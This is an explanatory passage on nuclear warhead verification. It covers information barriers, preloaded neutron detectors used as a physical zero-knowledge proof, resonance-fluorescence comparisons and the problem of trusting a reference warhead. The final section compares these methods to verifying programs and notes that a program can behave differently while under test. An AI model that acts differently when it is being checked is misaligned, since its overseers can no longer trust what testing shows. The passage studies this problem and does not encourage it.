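The UK–Norway Initiative began in 2007. Hoibraten (2011), in *The UK/Norway/VERTIC collaboration*, calls it the first collaboration between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state on verifying the dismantlement of warheads. The UK government (2010) describes an exercise in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement facility in Norway. Norway played the nuclear state, and Britain sent the inspectors, who tested two prototype information barriers that the countries had designed together. Joint design means both sides understand the device, but each still has to check that nobody has altered the copy being used. Information barriers and confidence in the verification process were still subjects of research in 2015, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative*.

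Philippe and colleagues suggest letting the inspector supply a barrier that the host never gives back:

1. The inspector brings a device whose only output is "pass" or "fail".
2. The host takes custody of it and checks its calibration.
3. The host tests the objects while the inspector watches, and seals the results without showing them.
4. The host keeps the device and examines it in any way it likes, including by taking it apart.
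5. If the host finds nothing wrong, it opens the results.

Step 4 checks whether the device tests for something other than what the parties agreed, a trick that could defeat the spur safe. But the host sees the results before the inspector does, so it could respond to a "fail" by claiming the device was rigged. As with other sealed commitments, a refusal to open would have to count as a failure, even though an honest host might have found a real trick.

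### Preloaded detectors

Glaser and colleagues proposed recording no secret measurements. They illustrate the idea with Alice, who has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that both hold the same number without revealing that number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob checks that the two totals match without learning how many marbles came from the bags.

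The three published a simpler version for warheads in *Nature* in 2014. A beam of neutrons passes through the object into a grid of detectors, each of which counts the neutrons that reach it. Suppose a detector would count 10,000 neutrons with nothing in the way and 3,000 behind a genuine warhead. The 10,000 figure is public, but the 3,000 figure is secret.

1. In private, the host exposes the detector to neutrons until it has recorded about 7,000.
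2. The host places the object in front of the detector, and both sides check that the beam delivers the agreed dose.
3. A genuine warhead adds about 3,000, which brings the total to about 10,000.
4. Both sides read the total.

An object that let only 2,000 neutrons through would bring the total to about 9,000, which is 1,000 below the expected 10,000. Neutrons arrive at random, so a count that averages $N$ has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt N$, which is 100 here. The shortfall is therefore about ten standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance.

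A detector behind a thicker part of the warhead might expect only 1,000 neutrons, so the host would preload it with 9,000. It would also end near 10,000, and the inspector would see the same flat image for any genuine warhead of any design. The random variation reveals nothing either, because the preload and the measurement both follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random arrivals, and so does their sum:

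$$\text{Poisson}(7{,}000)+\text{Poisson}(3{,}000)=\text{Poisson}(10{,}000).$$

The inspector could have generated these numbers on a computer at home, which is the usual test of a zero-knowledge proof. If the host instead preloaded exactly 7,000 every time, the totals would have a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{3{,}000}\approx55$. An inspector who saw enough totals could work out the secret count from their variation alone.

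### Why the inspector chooses the detectors

A host with a fake that lets 2,000 neutrons through could simply preload 8,000. To prevent this, the inspector decides which set of detectors goes with which object, after the host has prepared them all. One of the objects is a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine. With one fake and one reference, the possible totals are:

| | Reference warhead | Fake |
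|---|---|---|
| **Detectors paired as the host hoped** | 3,000 + 7,000 = 10,000 | 2,000 + 8,000 = 10,000 |
| **Detectors swapped** | 3,000 + 8,000 = 11,000 | 2,000 + 7,000 = 9,000 |

The inspector catches the host half the time. The host would do worse by preparing both sets for the fake, since the reference would then always fail. If there are a reference and 25 objects, one of them fake, the host escapes only if the single false preload is matched with the fake. That has a 1 in 26 chance of happening, so the inspector catches the host 96% of the time.

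Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, also allow for measurement error. Let $\beta$ be the chance that a wrongly paired object passes anyway. With $n$ objects, including the reference, a cheating host escapes with probability at most

$$\frac1n+\beta\Big(1-\frac1n\Big).$$

For ten objects and $\beta=0.1$ this is 19%. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here, and a payoff of 1 for failed cheating, the host would expect at most $1+3\times0.19=1.57$ from cheating and 3 from being honest. But the formula is no lower for a host that fakes nine of the ten objects than for one that fakes a single object. If cheating successfully would hide nine warheads, 19% may be too high, and the inspector can reduce it by repeating the test.

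Repetition also exposes a host that sets the preload halfway between what the reference and the fake each need. If a better fake lets 2,800 neutrons through and the host preloads every detector with 7,100, the reference ends near 10,100 and the fake near 9,900, each only one standard deviation from the expected 10,000. Over 25 repetitions, the combined error grows to five standard deviations.

### The experiments

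Philippe and colleagues tested the measurement on 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, arranged in a pattern to stand in for a warhead. They hid the cubes under an aluminium hood and placed seven detectors in a row behind them. Each detector was a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles stay until someone compresses the gel, so the tube keeps a running total without any electronics that either side could tamper with.

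The researchers preloaded the detectors to match the reference pattern, then tested that pattern and four fakes. They repeated each test ten times and added up the bubbles, for an expected total of 1,191 per detector. To measure the mismatch, they squared each detector's error, divided it by the expected variance, and summed the results. A genuine object should score about 7:

| Object | Mismatch | Probability of a genuine object scoring this high |
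|---|---|---|
| **Same pattern** | 6.6 | 47% |
| **Mirror image** | 453 | Below $10^{-16}$ |
| **One steel cube added** | 133 | Below $10^{-16}$ |
| **One steel cube removed** | 88 | About $3\times10^{-16}$ |
| **One steel cube replaced with aluminium** | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The last fake would have passed if the parties had agreed to reject only objects with a probability below 1%. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or more tests for such cases. The experiment used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. It also wasn't perfectly zero-knowledge, because the expected variance depended slightly on the reference pattern's counts. A host could make this leak as small as it liked by measuring the reference more often before preparing the preloads.

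Fast neutrons are also poor at distinguishing isotopes, so a fake containing the wrong grade of plutonium might pass. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) proposed a rival method to address this weakness. Each isotope absorbs and re-emits photons at its own set of energies. A beam of photons passes through the warhead and then strikes a foil containing the same isotopes in amounts that only the host knows. Shielded detectors measure only what the foil emits. A reading of 600 could come from a foil that would give 1,200 with no warhead in the way and a warhead that blocks half the photons, or from a foil that would give 1,000 and a warhead that blocks 40%. The inspector can't tell which, but two identical warheads tested with the same foil should give the same reading.

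In simulations with a model of a Soviet warhead, a pair of 21-second measurements detected a standard set of fakes more than 99.9% of the time. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian then tested the method on depleted uranium plates between sheets of plastic (*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, 2017). Fakes with lead in place of all the uranium differed from the genuine object by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, and one with half the uranium replaced differed by 4.6. The genuine object, measured again the next day, differed from its first reading by 1.7, below their alarm level of 3.

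Most realistic warheads are much thicker, and their isotopes give weaker signals, so the same equipment would take thousands of times longer. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could test a warhead in 15 to 20 minutes per orientation, or about 5 hours in the worst case. They did not test fakes with the right isotopes in the wrong shape.

This method isn't zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees full readings at many energies and might combine them to calculate the secret quantities. The host can add plates of unknown thickness in front of the warhead, so the inspector learns at most an upper limit for the warhead and plates together. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* demonstrated a similar approach with neutrons and a secret filter. It concludes that 1 to 2 kg of weapons-grade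 plutonium in the filter would make the upper limits too high to be informative.

More recent work goes beyond the measurement itself. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, built an electronics-free sensor whose material makes its readings hard to fake. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a system for exchanging encrypted data and tracking warheads. According to the paper, the physical zero-knowledge methods often need specialised hardware and provide only limited, one-time measurements.

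### How does anyone know that the reference is real?

All these comparisons show only that the objects are alike. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the preloaded-detector method for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They warn that all the objects a host declares could match one another and still be equivalent to empty containers.

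The usual answer is to take the reference warhead from a deployed missile that the inspector picks at random during an unannounced visit. A country that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to arm many of them with fakes. The inspector could also add warheads from several other missiles to the comparison. If at least one warhead is real and all the items compared match, then all of them are real.

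This is persuasive but isn't proof, and the inspector still has to make sure nobody swaps the warhead between the missile and the test. With preloaded detectors, the reference must also be present at every later inspection, so both sides have to guard a live warhead for years. Kemp and colleagues' method can reuse an earlier reading of the reference, so the two sides need joint custody only of the foil and any plates. Vavrek and colleagues consider how to establish the first reference an open question, because the answer depends on classified details of how a country handles its stockpile.

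Marleau and colleagues' other main concern is that mistakes can leak secrets. If the beam failed to turn on, the detector in the example would show 7,000, and the inspector could subtract that from 10,000 to get 3,000. Smaller errors leak information gradually, over repeated measurements. With a beam that is always 1% too weak, a detector that expects 3,000 neutrons ends near 9,970 and one that expects 6,000 ends near 9,940. The inspector can't tell the two detectors apart from a single pair of readings, but can from the averages of 400 pairs.

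One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before anyone reads them, so that the inspector sees the totals without knowing where each came from. Marleau and colleagues caution that the spread of the totals might still reveal something. The host could instead check the totals before the inspector sees them, but a host allowed to withhold bad results can also hide a failed test.

### Warheads and programs

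The inspector's late choice carries over most directly to programs. Marleau and colleagues consider it one of the most valuable parts of the protocol and note that it works with any kind of measurement. The random tests of sealed programs and the random choice of machines to take apart, both described earlier, use the same idea.

The flat image also shows that a result can be long and still be safe. The inspector sees a number from every detector, but could have predicted the numbers from a genuine warhead. The safest result from inspecting a program would likewise look the same for every acceptable program.

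The reference problem doesn't affect CliqueBot, because each player compares the other's program with its own, which it wrote and trusts. A country can't use its own warhead as the reference, since the other side's design is different. But the problem does arise for programs if two players compare theirs with a standard program that neither has examined.

Preloading relies on the physics of the detector, which adds up neutron counts and keeps only the total. Programs need encryption to get the same effect. More importantly, plutonium absorbs neutrons the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, and a large change to a warhead usually changes the counts at some angle or energy. Testing a program is less reliable because the program can behave differently during the test.

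A warhead that passes inspection is dismantled while inspectors keep track of it, so it can't be used later, whereas a program that passes still has to act. But the host can keep undeclared warheads, just as player 2 can keep a second program.
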